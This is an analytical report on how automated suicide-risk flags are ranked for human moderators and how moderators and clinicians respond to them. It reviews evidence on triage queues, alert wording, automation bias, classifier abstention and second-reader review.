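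Later work on harassment suggests choosing posts that differ from one another, because the highest-scoring messages often repeat the same point. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CST*, grouped similar messages within each discussion and picked from each group in turn. When they could pick only 60 messages from 20 discussions on the Chinese platform Weibo, this method found 58 harmful messages on average, compared with 55 when they picked by score alone. Reviewers also worked at least 27% faster with the grouped display than with a reference display, but this was measured in controlled tasks, not live moderation.

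For Dana, a selection like this might include one post about exhaustion and one about the school fair, whereas ranking by score might give the moderator two posts about exhaustion. The Weibo test is weak evidence for this use because near-duplicate text linked 89 of its 136 discussions.

### Urgency that changes while a post waits

The discount in time-biased gain reflects the chance that a reader runs out of time before reaching a post. It does not account for how soon the person who wrote it may be in danger, so someone reached after 40 minutes counts the same whether the danger was a week or ten minutes away.

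*Triaging Content Severity in Online Mental Health Forums* (2017) found that when moderators were the first to answer an urgent post, they took more than four hours on average. Other users usually answered worrying posts before moderators did.

A queue can treat timing separately from severity. In one set-up, Krishnan and colleagues had a language model grade each post from 0 to 3 on eight dimensions, including how immediate the danger seemed and how desperate the wording was. A platform could use the grade for immediacy to decide which posts moderators read first within a band. That grade would still come from the text, though, and Dana's post doesn't mention a time.

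*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), a paper on general content moderation, describes three orders in which platforms review posts. The first ranks posts by their probability of breaking a rule. The second multiplies that probability by a post's recent views, and the third by the views it is still expected to get. Counting views makes sense when a post harms its audience, but views could be a poor guide to the danger a post's author is in, because no friend has answered a suicidal post that nobody has seen.

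The researchers' own method accounts for what a platform may learn by waiting. In their example, a new video might soon lose its audience or go viral, and moderators can find out which by reviewing something else for one period. In simulations with real YouTube view counts and artificial probabilities of rule-breaking, a simplified version of the method reduced harmful views by at least 3.6% compared with the existing review orders.

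Part of this could work for a suicide queue, which could be reordered whenever something new arrives. Dana's post would move up at once if a friend commented "Tell me where you are." Deliberately delaying a review to see how things develop is much harder to defend, because a wrong guess could lead to a death rather than a few thousand extra views.

New comments can also change how much a moderator could help. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compares ranking by risk alone with ranking by risk multiplied by how much a review could change and how much that change would matter. In its test, which used wrong answers rather than suicidal posts, both rankings caught almost the same share of errors, so the benefit of the second depends on catching the errors where a review matters most. If Dana's friend is already on the phone with her, someone with the same score and no comments may need the moderator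 more.

### Quick cases first

Shing and colleagues wanted the measure to favour people whom readers can assess quickly, so that they find more people at risk in the same time. If two people are equally at risk, the one with less to read should come first. In the 30-minute example, if one has written 5,000 words and the other 200, putting the shorter record first raises their combined gain from 0.973 to 0.983.

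The difference for one pair is tiny, but a platform that tuned its ranking to this measure would apply the same preference to everyone. The effect is stronger when nobody knows who is at risk. Suppose Amir has a 60% chance of being at high risk and takes a minute to assess, while Beth has a 30% chance and takes ten seconds. The measure puts Beth first, although she is half as likely to be at high risk. In a long queue, people like Amir might keep waiting behind quicker cases.

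A platform can limit how long people wait because they wrote a lot by using reading time to set the order only among people with similar risk scores. It can also give long records to separate moderators, so that they don't compete with single posts. Either choice may reduce the number of at-risk people moderators find per hour, but that tradeoff seems reasonable.

### People nobody reads

In the worked example, a high-risk person ranked below 999 people not at risk would add only about 0.007 to the total, so a ranking can score well while permanently leaving some people at the bottom. Those people may have something in common, such as never mentioning death or writing in a dialect that the classifier scores badly.

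The classifier also learns nothing from posts that nobody reads. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) proposes a method that weighs what the algorithm can learn from reviews against the harm from unreviewed posts and the delays from a crowded queue.

Moderators could reserve some reading time for posts that the ranking would leave out. On the platform with 4,000 flags a day, they could read the top 2,700 and choose 300 at random from the other 1,300. Each of those 1,300 posts would then have about a 23% chance of review. The lowest 1,000 previously had no chance, but moderators would no longer be certain to read the posts ranked 2,701 to 3,000.

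Some of the reserved places could go to the oldest posts instead. This would stop a post from waiting forever, and a late offer of support may be welcome even when the post no longer shows how its author feels. But the oldest posts are not a random sample, so they are less useful for checking the ranking.

Reading some posts at random also shows how many suicidal posts the ranking misses. If three of the 300 randomly chosen posts expressed suicidal thoughts, about 13 of the 1,300 posts they were drawn from would too, and moderators would leave about ten of those unread that day. This is only a rough estimate because it relies on a single day's sample.

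## What do moderators do with automated flags?

Moving Dana's post up the queue helps her only if a moderator reads it sooner and responds well. Researchers have tested many classifiers on stored posts but have rarely studied the people who receive the flags. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) is the main exception. It compared moderators' replies at ReachOut, an Australian mental health service for young people, in the four years before the service began using an automated triage tool and the 14 months after.

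### Four bands at ReachOut

ReachOut runs a forum for people aged 14 to 25. Staff and trained young volunteers read it and reply with encouragement or details of support services. In a 2013 survey, about 77% of visitors to the site reported high or very high distress, so worrying posts are presumably much more common there than on a general platform.

From August 2016, a classifier put each new message into one of four bands.

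| Band | What it means | What the moderator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Other members can deal with it | Nothing |
| Amber | Important but not urgent | Wait for other members to answer, and step in if nobody does |
| Red | The author is probably in distress, or the message may upset others | Reply as soon as possible |
| Crisis | The author or someone they know is at risk of harm | Reply as soon as possible and, if appropriate, follow the forum's escalation procedure |

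A sidebar listed the amber, red and crisis messages that no moderator had answered, and a label below each message showed its band. Moderators could still browse the rest of the forum.

The classifier was trained on 947 messages that three readers had labelled. On another 280, its F1 score was 0.84 for separating green messages from the rest, but only 0.60 for separating the two urgent bands from the other two. If precision and sensitivity were equal, a score of 0.60 would mean that four in ten messages marked urgent were not urgent, and that the classifier missed four in ten urgent messages. Some of the missed messages would still have reached the sidebar as amber.

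### Faster replies, but few extra ones

The study covers three periods. Until August 2016, moderators worked without the tool. The researchers later ran the classifier over those old messages so that they could compare the same bands across periods. For the next 114 days, moderators had the tool but no guidance on using it. In late November 2016 they all received detailed training, and the last period ran from then until October 2017.

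The table shows how many messages from ordinary members got a reply from a moderator, and the median wait for the first reply.

| Band | Answered before launch | Answered after launch | Answered after training | Wait before launch | Wait after launch | Wait after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 33.6% | 21.6% | 44.1% | 38 min | 22 min | 33 min |
| Amber | 65.2% | 59.7% | 60.2% | 2 h 9 min | 33 min | 30 min |
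| Red | 75.8% | 65.5% | 80.1% | 2 h 10 min | 42 min | 26 min |
| Crisis | 80.6% | 81.1% | 81.6% | 2 h 23 min | 47 min | 29 min |

Moderators replied to about the same share of crisis messages after the training as before launch. They answered 261 of the 320 crisis messages posted after the training, compared with the 258 they would have answered at the old rate. But the median wait for a reply fell by 80%, and very long waits became less common. The middle half of the waits spanned more than seven hours before launch and about an hour and a quarter after the training.

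Moderators already answered urgent messages more often than others before the classifier launched. Without seeing any labels, they answered about a third of the messages it later marked green and four-fifths of those it marked crisis, which left little room to answer more of the urgent ones. The tool seems to have affected when moderators replied more than whether they replied.

The fall in replies to amber messages was partly deliberate. Moderators were trained to answer these only if other members had overlooked them, and the tool let them mark a message as resolved once other members had responded.

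### How much of the change came from the tool?

The study had no control group, such as a similar forum without the bands. It also treated the four years before launch as a single block, so if moderators had gradually become faster between 2012 and 2016, some of the measured improvement would reflect that trend rather than the tool.

A group of new volunteers also joined around the time of the training. Based on the published counts, moderators answered about 17 messages a day before launch, 28 after launch and 53 after training. In the researchers' statistical models, the number of moderators active when a message appeared was the best predictor of the wait in every band.

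The timing suggests the tool helped, because most of the fall in waits for urgent messages came right after launch, before the new volunteers arrived. Waits fell even though members were by then posting about 89 messages a day, up from an earlier average of 43. But moderators answered only 30 crisis messages in those 114 days, too few for a precise estimate.

Milne and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the tool shortened waits for crisis messages. In the abstract, they report that triage made a significant difference for the other three bands but not for crisis messages, after adjusting for moderator and member activity. In the results section, they report a significant coefficient for crisis messages too (−0.17, p = 0.001), where a negative coefficient means shorter waits. They also found a significant difference between waits before launch and after training. The difference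 between the first two periods narrowly missed their strict threshold (p = 0.007, against a required 0.004), and the abstract may refer to that comparison.

The waits in the table cover only messages that got a reply, which leaves out 59 crisis messages in the last period. This could make the forum look faster than it was, but it doesn't explain the drop in waits. Before launch, about 40% of all crisis messages got a reply within 2 hours 23 minutes, compared with about 41% within 29 minutes after training.

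A bigger limitation is that the researchers assumed the flags were correct. If the classifier wrongly marked a message red and a moderator sensibly left it alone, they counted the message as unanswered. They also left out replies from other members and trainee moderators, although a moderator may hold back because someone else is already helping. The researchers didn't measure members' wellbeing, so it is unclear whether faster replies helped the people who got them. The tool probably helped moderators reach urgent messages sooner, but the study can't show by how much.

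### What moderators may stop looking for

Milne and colleagues warn that moderators who rely on the list may stop looking for urgent messages elsewhere. If the classifier then wrongly marks a suicidal message green, moderators could be more likely to overlook it than if they had no tool. As precautions, the researchers tuned the classifier to favour sensitivity over precision and gave ordinary members a way to add a message to the list, much as friends' reports can bring a post to Facebook's moderators.

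After launch, the share of green messages that moderators answered fell by more than a third. This is consistent with the warning, but the number of messages had also doubled, and moderators may simply have run out of time. After the training and the arrival of the volunteers, the share rose above its original level, although moderators still left more than half of the green messages unanswered.

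These figures cannot show whether moderators answered urgent messages less often once the list existed if the classifier had wrongly marked them green. To check, someone would have to find those messages. Milne and colleagues planned to study the effect of such mistakes later.

### Pop-ups and passive warnings

Most other evidence on how people respond to suicide flags comes from clinicians. Clinicians can question the patient and usually have their medical record, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to what a moderator would do.

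*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 71 clinicians, most of them doctors, in neurology clinics at an American medical centre. Not all of these clinics routinely asked patients about suicide. A model used each patient's record to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. It flagged patients at 2% or above, which occurred in 596 of 7,732 visits.

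The trial randomly assigned each of these visits to one of two warnings. In one group, a pop-up message interrupted the clinician. In the other, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a panel beside the patient's details, and the clinician could hover over them to see the same message.

| | Pop-up | Passive warning |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to screen the patient | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
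| Record contains a risk assessment after that decision | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The rate at which clinicians decided to screen was about 11 times higher with the pop-up. Walsh and colleagues describe it as 18 times higher, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The same flag led to very different behaviour depending on how the clinician saw it. In the same clinics a year earlier, when there were no warnings, 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk included a recorded assessment, so the passive warning was apparently no better than no warning.

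Even with the pop-up, clinicians decided against screening in more than half of the visits. When they did decide to screen, the record contained no assessment nearly half the time. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, and others may have picked the option that dismissed the pop-up.

The clinicians who ignored the pop-up were not clearly wrong. The model estimated the average flagged patient's risk at a little over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days. The patients' records showed no attempts, though they might omit any treated at other hospitals. The gap still suggests that the model overstated the risk in these clinics. The trial measured whether clinicians responded to the flag, not whether they responded correctly.

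The study by Walsh and colleagues was also too short to show how people respond when they see such warnings all day. Each clinician saw about four pop-ups in six months, and a platform moderator might see more flags than that in ten minutes. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to stop responding to frequent alerts, which is known as alert fatigue. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes a test of a suicide risk model in three American health systems, which should add evidence on clinicians.

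### Following the machine, or one's own first impression

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion, or the absence of one, over other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on it by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

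Ryan, Yang and colleagues gave 420 American primary care physicians a written case about an invented patient with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) (*Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, 2025). Each physician first judged whether the patient was a good candidate for treatment or referral, then saw an AI tool's recommendation and made a final decision. The table shows how many changed their minds.

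| Physician's first view | AI recommended action | AI recommended no action |
|---|---|---|
| Not a good candidate | 67% changed | 18% changed |
| Good candidate | 5% changed | 22% changed |

Two-thirds of the physicians who had decided against treatment changed their decision when the AI recommended it. Only about a fifth of those who had decided to treat changed theirs when the AI recommended against it. Some physicians changed their minds even when the AI agreed with them, so the advice did not cause every change. Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians may worry more about liability if they ignore a recommendation to act. Moderators might have a similar worry, because there would be a record of the flag they dismissed if the person later died.

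Among physicians who had opposed treatment and then saw the AI recommend it, only 27% said they would have decided differently without the AI. So asking moderators whether flags influence them may not reveal much. A longer explanation of the tool made no difference to the physicians' decisions. The cases were hypothetical and did not involve a suicide flag. The study also did not establish which decision was right, so some physicians who changed their minds may have made better decisions.

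People also tend to accept advice that confirms what they already think. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students recommendations from a mock AI triage system. Participants trusted the recommendations more and accepted them more readily when they matched their own diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the system disagreed with them. If moderators behave the same way, one who first thinks Dana is joking may discount a high score, while one who is already worried may treat the same score as proof.

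Some clinicians are biased against AI. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023), 83 psychiatrists and trainees reviewed summaries and treatment recommendations for an invented patient with depression. Half believed that an AI had produced them, and half believed that the patient's psychiatrist had. The material was identical, but those who believed it came from an AI rated the summaries 3.07 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.48 among those who believed it came from the psychiatrist. This distrust may not protect against bad advice. Maslej and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which psychiatrists rated incorrect recommendations as less useful but still made worse decisions after seeing them.

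These findings don't all agree, and the participants had quite different jobs. The radiologists had also learned to trust a system whose first ten suggestions were correct. By contrast, if suicidal posts are so rare that only one flag in 50 is correct, moderators soon learn that most flags are wrong and may start dismissing them too quickly.

By contrast, unflagged posts are rarely suicidal, so moderators would have good reason to trust the absence of a flag and little chance of discovering the posts the classifier missed. They might therefore be too sceptical of flags and also too trusting of unflagged posts. This is a guess based on the arithmetic, because none of these experiments tested moderators. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that research on automation bias is limited across workplaces that use modern AI.

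### What clinicians want to know about a flag

A flag that comes without reasons gives its reader nothing to check. Brown, Benhamou and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention*, asked mental health clinicians how they would respond if a medical records system flagged a patient for suicide risk. Of the 68 who completed the survey, 94% wanted to know which facts had led to the flag, and 88% expected those facts to influence the treatment they gave.

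Almost all the clinicians would change their plans if the flag reflected an increase in suicidal thoughts, but only 31% would do so for a heart condition and 25% for middle age. A model may use such facts because they improve its predictions, even if they don't cause suicide. Brown and colleagues warn that clinicians may ignore a flag whose reasons look irrelevant, or may treat the listed facts as causes and try to fix the wrong problem. Facebook's 2018 classifier used the hour and the day, and a moderator could find a reason like "posted late on a Sunday" equally puzzling.

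The survey also asked what clinicians would do based only on a flag and its explanation. The most common choice, at 91%, was to make a safety plan with the patient. But even a correct flag can lead to a poor response, since 21% would have asked the patient to agree to a "no-suicide contract", a promise not to attempt suicide, which specialists generally advise against.

Of the clinicians, 87% thought that missing someone at high risk was worse than a false alarm, and just over half of these thought it was at least five times worse. Someone who considers it exactly five times worse should accept up to five false flags for each extra person found, but a classifier like RallyPoint's would produce about 47 for each suicidal post at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. People who say they want a system that misses nobody may still stop reading its flags. In Healio's *Features of suicide risk flags detected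 via machine learning*, Brown similarly warned that clinicians might come to ignore flags from an overly sensitive algorithm.

These were survey answers, not observations of clinicians at work. The clinicians volunteered through mailing lists and social media, and half of those who completed the survey listed suicide prevention as a specialty, so they may have been unusually willing to act.

### Moderators' own accounts

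*I Want to Be Stepping in More* (Perry, Lamont-Mills and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 15 professional moderators from three organisations that run online mental health forums. The moderators worked in the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Canada, and all had relevant qualifications, mostly in counselling, psychology or social work. The interviews, held in 2019 and 2020, were about supporting people in a suicidal crisis rather than about classifiers, but they describe the conditions in which a moderator would receive a flag.

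The moderators struggled with not knowing what happened next. Members were anonymous, and some never returned to the forum. Emergency services didn't report back, and a shift could end in the middle of a crisis. Because so many people used the forum, one moderator assumed that some members must have died by suicide, but had no way of finding out.

This uncertainty burdens moderators and makes it hard for them to learn from experience. A radiologist can eventually find out whether a patient had cancer, but a moderator who dismisses a flag on Dana's post may never hear whether that was a mistake. Without that feedback, the moderator can't work out how far to trust the next flag or their own judgement.

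Many of the moderators also wanted to do more than their employers allowed. Their job was to identify people at risk and direct them to crisis services, although many were trained to offer support themselves. One was helping a member who had spent hours on the phone to a crisis team and felt let down, but could only suggest contacting the same team again. Another, who had moved into a leadership role, said the organisation had to train moderators to "scale back a lot of their skills". Better flags would not solve this problem, because the moderators already knew who was in trouble.

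The moderators found it harder to make judgements from text alone because they couldn't hear a voice or see a face. They found posts especially difficult to interpret when the writer was very distressed or seemed to be writing in a second language. They also worried about how to word their replies, because they had to ask about danger and explain where to get help without overwhelming the person.

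All 15 moderators said their workload was overwhelming at times. On one forum, moderators read every post, and one of them regretted that this left less time for the posts that showed risk. The triage tool at ReachOut addressed this problem. But moderators also had to welcome members, settle arguments, check posts against lists of worrying words and enforce the rules, often while someone was in crisis. One contrasted this with the single focus of one-to-one work and said moderating was probably more stressful than it had seemed at the start.

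Editing posts also troubled the moderators. To protect other members, they sometimes had to remove details from a message in which someone had finally described how they felt. Some members reacted with anger or shame, and some left. Meta's moderators, who check posts for both danger and rule violations, may face a similar conflict, although they don't usually talk to the person afterwards.

The first author had worked as an online moderator for five years, which probably made it easier to recruit participants and understand their work. That experience may also have influenced which themes stood out. With 15 volunteers, the study shows what the job can be like but not how common each experience is.

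### Commercial moderators

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025) reports that commercial moderators for large platforms often have to decide within about 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift. At 240 words a minute, a moderator could read 40 to 120 words in that time. Dana's post and her friends' first two comments would fit easily, but a long thread or her earlier posts would not. These times are for content moderation in general, and a specialist suicide team may have longer.

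Recent research on these moderators mostly examines how the work affects them. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* measured moderators' mental health, and *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025) followed their wellbeing for 18 months during a resilience programme. *Trauma behind the algorithm* (2026) examines the violent material moderators have to review, including suicide. Distressed or exhausted moderators may well make worse decisions, but none of this research measured how often moderators accept a suicide flag or whether they are right to.

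### Chatbot teams, schools and parents

Studies of crisis-line staff who act on automated flags are also hard to find. The closest recent evidence comes from *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), which covers a team of trained counsellors who responded to alerts from Sona, a mental health chatbot. The alerts came from a questionnaire that asked users about thoughts of death or self-harm and, in the second phase, a language model that read their conversations.

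Each alert went to a group chat, where the first counsellor to take it posted an "eyes" emoji to let the others know. The system kept reminding counsellors until they recorded the outcome, which they did for all 365 alerts. In the second phase, counsellors first tried to contact the user after a median of seven minutes, although the researchers could calculate this for only 91 of the 284 alerts.

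Counsellors responded quickly but reached only 73 of the 172 people (42%) who triggered an alert in that phase. They completed 71 assessments, each starting with standard screening questions. In 30 of these, the person answered no to every question about recent suicidal thoughts or past attempts, and the person reported having suicidal thoughts at that moment in only one. Glasner and colleagues treated an alert as a reason to ask questions, not as a finding, and these results support that choice. The results do not show that the 30 alerts were false, because people can feel differently a few hours later or prefer not to tell a stranger on the phone.

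The staff worked around the clock, but only on weekdays. The questionnaire was available only during those hours, so nearly all of its alerts arrived when someone was on duty. People could talk to the chatbot at any time, and eight of the 50 alerts from those conversations came at weekends.

American schools also lack staff to review flags at all hours. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) explains that many schools, short of counsellors and psychologists, have bought software that monitors students' computer use for signs of distress. The researchers' account in TIME describes schools that automatically send suicide alerts to the police at weekends and during holidays, when no staff are available to review them first.

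During school hours, the response depended on who received the alert. A teacher told the researchers that the school had suspended a student with a mental health problem instead of sending them to a counsellor. But K-12 Dive reported that, in the same set of interviews, staff and health care providers also described alerts that had identified students at imminent risk whom nothing else at the school would have detected.

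Nobody knows how typical either outcome is. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025) cites a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers reported that their schools used monitoring technology, but there are no up-to-date public figures on its use across the country. According to District Administration's summary, RAND advised schools to track false positives, disciplinary action and police involvement after alerts. Without those records, a school can't tell whether its staff use the alerts to help students or to punish them.

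When Alongside, a school chatbot, detects a possible risk, it asks the student whether it has understood correctly before involving any staff (*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, 2025). If the student confirms a serious problem, school staff get an automatic message. If the student denies it, someone from the company's clinical team reads the conversation within 24 hours. This review gives some protection to a student who is in danger but doesn't want to admit it.

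Parents who receive an alert can talk to their child, but a moderator looking at Dana's post doesn't know her as a parent would and has no easy way to ask her. Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, surveyed 217 parents who had recently received an alert from a phone monitoring app. Parents commonly told the child that they loved them and asked questions to learn more. The app's makers deliberately set it to flag too much, but the researchers left out parents who felt no concern after reading the alert. The results therefore show how worried parents act, not how often parents dismiss a flag.

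### What large platforms have not published

Meta, OpenAI and other large companies have published almost nothing about what their reviewers do with suicide flags. Meta reports more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025, but not how many flagged posts its moderators read, so the share of flags that led to a referral is unknown. It would be about one in ten if they read 190,000 posts, and about one in a thousand if they read 19 million.

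Meta hasn't published how many flags its moderators dismiss, how often two moderators agree about the same post, or how often the second review overturns the first. In 2017, Facebook described faster reports to local authorities but gave no actual times. OpenAI hasn't published how long its reviews of trusted-contact alerts take in practice or how often its reviewers decide against sending a notice.

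Even with those figures, outsiders would need to know how careful readers judged the same posts. If moderators accepted 95% of flags, that could mean the classifier was excellent or that moderators were approving every flag they saw.

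## How can a review be designed so that moderators judge the post and not the score?

A company can make moderators less likely to approve flags automatically by changing what they see, when they see it and who else must agree before anyone calls the police. Few of these changes have been tested on moderators, so the case for most of them rests on studies of other people or on arithmetic.

### What a moderator can add

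A moderator can read Dana's post together with her friends' replies and, if the platform allows it, what she wrote last week. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026) lists quotation, sarcasm, fiction and talk about another person as things that can change a Reddit post's meaning. Someone who shares Dana's language and culture may notice these at once. A moderator can also ask her what she meant, and can be held responsible for what happens next. If police go to her home, someone should be able to explain why with a better reason than a score of 0.83.

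A moderator with 10 to 30 seconds per post can do little of this, and can't wait for Dana to answer a question. A moderator without clinical training may also not know what to ask. Even the qualified moderators Perry and colleagues interviewed were sometimes unsure whether people had answered honestly about their safety. In a quick first review, a moderator can realistically decide only whether a post needs a longer look.

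### "May need a reply soon" or "high suicide risk"

The label "High suicide risk" makes a claim about Dana that the classifier cannot support. "May need a reply soon" avoids that claim, but a busy moderator might treat it as routine.

The closest evidence on wording comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of invented calls to a crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion.

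Some participants received no AI advice. Others saw either a recommendation, such as to call the police, or a flag indicating that the model had detected a risk of violence. The advice came from either an unbiased model or one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The table shows how much the model's advice multiplied the odds that a participant would call the police, where 1 means no effect.

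| Participants | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Others | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Without advice, participants showed no clear bias. When they received the biased recommendations, the odds that they would call the police were about 1.5 times higher for Black men than for white men, and 1.5 to 1.7 times higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. Clinical experience did little to reduce these disparities. The biased flags did not produce them.

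The milder advice also had a drawback, because people without clinical training hardly responded to flags even when the model was unbiased. The groups also differed in more than wording, since participants in the recommendation groups got advice on every call, while those in the flag groups saw nothing when the model's output was for medical help.

This experiment doesn't show that "may need a reply soon" is better than "high suicide risk". The first phrase is a mild recommendation and the second is a description, so the results could even be read as favouring the second. An accurate description, such as "resembles posts that readers judged suicidal", would avoid both the recommendation in the first phrase and the inaccuracy of the second. Any step the flag recommends, such as reading the post soon, should do little harm if the flag is wrong. The experiment gives good reason not to print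 "call the police" on a flag.

### When to show the score

A moderator who sees the score can tell whether a post barely passed the threshold or passed it easily, but can also easily misread the score as the chance of a suicide attempt. If the company instead shows the share of similar posts that turn out to be suicidal, a low figure such as 8% may lead moderators to clear every post. Adam and colleagues consider risk scores similar to their flags because neither recommends an action, but they did not test scores.

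Hiding the score may achieve less than it seems to. In a ranked queue, moderators know that the post at the top scored highest. They also know that every post in the queue has been flagged or reported, so they expect to find something wrong.

Moderators can also record a first judgement before the software reveals the score. The score can still influence their final decision, since many physicians in Ryan and colleagues' experiment changed their first decision after seeing the AI's advice. But if both decisions are recorded, the company can see how often moderators change their minds after seeing the score, and a senior reader can check whether those changes were improvements.

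If the extra step takes five seconds a post, a team that reads 3,000 posts a day would need just over four more hours a day. The company could reduce that time by asking for a first judgement on only one post in ten. It could also mix in some posts that scored just below the threshold, so that moderators can't assume the classifier has flagged everything they read.

### Highlighted phrases

Highlighting the most worrying phrases saves a moderator almost no time on most posts, because most posts are short. In a 2026 competition that used 1,635 Reddit posts, the median post had 38 words, which takes about ten seconds to read. Highlights could save several minutes on a post of 2,000 words, but on a short post they may lead a moderator to read only the highlighted words.

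Programs in the competition had to grade each post and copy out the phrases that supported the grade. Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, whose program came third of 53 on the public leaderboard, argued in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) that such phrases let a reviewer check the system against the post instead of deferring to it. If the program highlights "kill me now" in a joke about exams, the moderator can see the mistake immediately. But the researchers also warned that a tool that appears to explain itself encourages people to stop checking.

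Li, Li and Gao describe a limit to this kind of check in another September paper from the same competition. Their program can select only exact phrases from the post, so it can't invent evidence. But the part that assigns the grade reads the whole post, so an exact quotation doesn't prove that the phrase caused the prediction. A screen might highlight "manage fine without me" in Dana's post when her friends' comments had raised the score more. A company could test this by deleting the phrase and scoring the post again. If the score falls only from 0.83 to 0.80, most of it came from something else.

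The phrases also depend on the grade, so they are not an independent check on it. Shelat and colleagues first predict a post's grade, then give that grade to the seven models, which look for phrases that fit it. If the predicted grade is the lowest, their program shows no phrases. Li, Li and Gao use the same rule, as does *Beyond Risk Prediction* (October 2026).

The rule makes sense in the competition, because annotators had marked no phrases in 588 of the 611 lowest-grade posts. On a platform, a suicidal post graded too low would reach the moderator with nothing highlighted under the same rule. Highlights are probably most useful for finding the relevant part of a long post, as long as the moderator also reads the sentences around them.

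### Letting the classifier abstain

Most classifiers grade every post, even when confidence is low. Sawhney, Neerkaje and Gaur (2022), in *A Risk-Averse Mechanism for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media*, built one that can withhold a grade and send the case to a person for immediate review. They tested it on 500 Reddit users whom psychiatrists had sorted into five levels, from people offering support to people who had attempted suicide.

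The training method works like a bet. The classifier divides its confidence among the five levels and a reserve. The share on the correct level is multiplied by a reward, the shares on wrong levels are lost, and the reserve keeps its value. If the reward is 3, betting on a level is worthwhile only if it has more than a one in three chance of being correct. The classifier therefore learns to reserve more on difficult cases, and the company decides how large the reserve must be to count as abstaining.

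| Share of users on whom the classifier abstained | Share of those withheld predictions that were wrong | Share of all users still given a wrong level |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52% |
| 15% | 83% | 39% |
| 50% | 65% | 27% |

According to the abstract, the classifier withheld 83% of its incorrect predictions, but by the paper's formula, 83% is the share of withheld predictions that were wrong. For every 100 users, the classifier withheld about 12 wrong predictions and still made 39 others, so it avoided about a quarter of its errors. *RISE* (2024) reports that a later classifier withheld 84% of incorrect predictions on Reddit data, which would be a far better result if the figure refers to all of that classifier's errors.

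Abstaining on the right cases is still useful because it sends moderators the posts on which the classifier is least reliable, without a grade that might sway them. But if a classifier abstained on 15% of a million daily posts, moderators would have 150,000 extra posts to read. The same rate would produce 600 abstentions if applied only to 4,000 flagged posts. Abstention also can't help when a classifier is confident and wrong, and Sawhney and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may confidently assign a low risk level to someone at high risk.

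Song and colleagues accept their first classifier's result only if its confidence score is below 0.005 or above 0.995. They send the remaining, uncertain posts to a language model instead of a person. This saves staff time, but the language model's instructions make "non-suicide" the default, so some doubtful posts may be cleared without a moderator learning about the doubt.

### A second reader and a clinician on call

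A second reader can prevent many mistaken emergency calls but may also block some that are needed. Suppose 1,000 posts look serious and 20 of them are real emergencies. Each reader recognises 90% of the real emergencies and wrongly sees an emergency in 5% of the other posts. One reader alone would make 49 unnecessary calls and miss two emergencies. If two readers judge independently and both must agree, they would make two or three unnecessary calls but miss about four emergencies.

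The real benefit would probably be smaller, because an ambiguous post can mislead both readers in the same way. It would be smaller still if the second reader saw the first one's conclusion before reading the post. A company can reduce the missed emergencies by sending disagreements to a third person instead of dropping them. The company also needs a time limit, so that a post about immediate danger doesn't wait too long for another reader.

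That third person could be a clinician. An earlier review by Perry and colleagues found that moderators with personal experience of mental illness had between two days and six months of training, and that some had to contact a clinical supervisor when they identified someone at risk. A clinician may know better what to ask Dana and which answers would be worrying. But a clinician who sees only the same twelve words still has to guess, and other staff may defer to that guess because of the clinician's job title.

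Cost is another objection, because covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five full-time clinicians once holidays and illness are included. A small forum could share a rota with other forums, or have a clinician write its procedures and review past decisions. For the most serious cases, a clinician would be most useful if the platform gave them a way to speak to the person.

### Checking unflagged posts

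All of these designs concern posts that reach a moderator. To look for suicidal posts that don't, a company can have careful readers check a random sample of unflagged posts. Suppose they read 3,000 and find none that is suicidal. If a share *p* of unflagged posts were suicidal, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* would be:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

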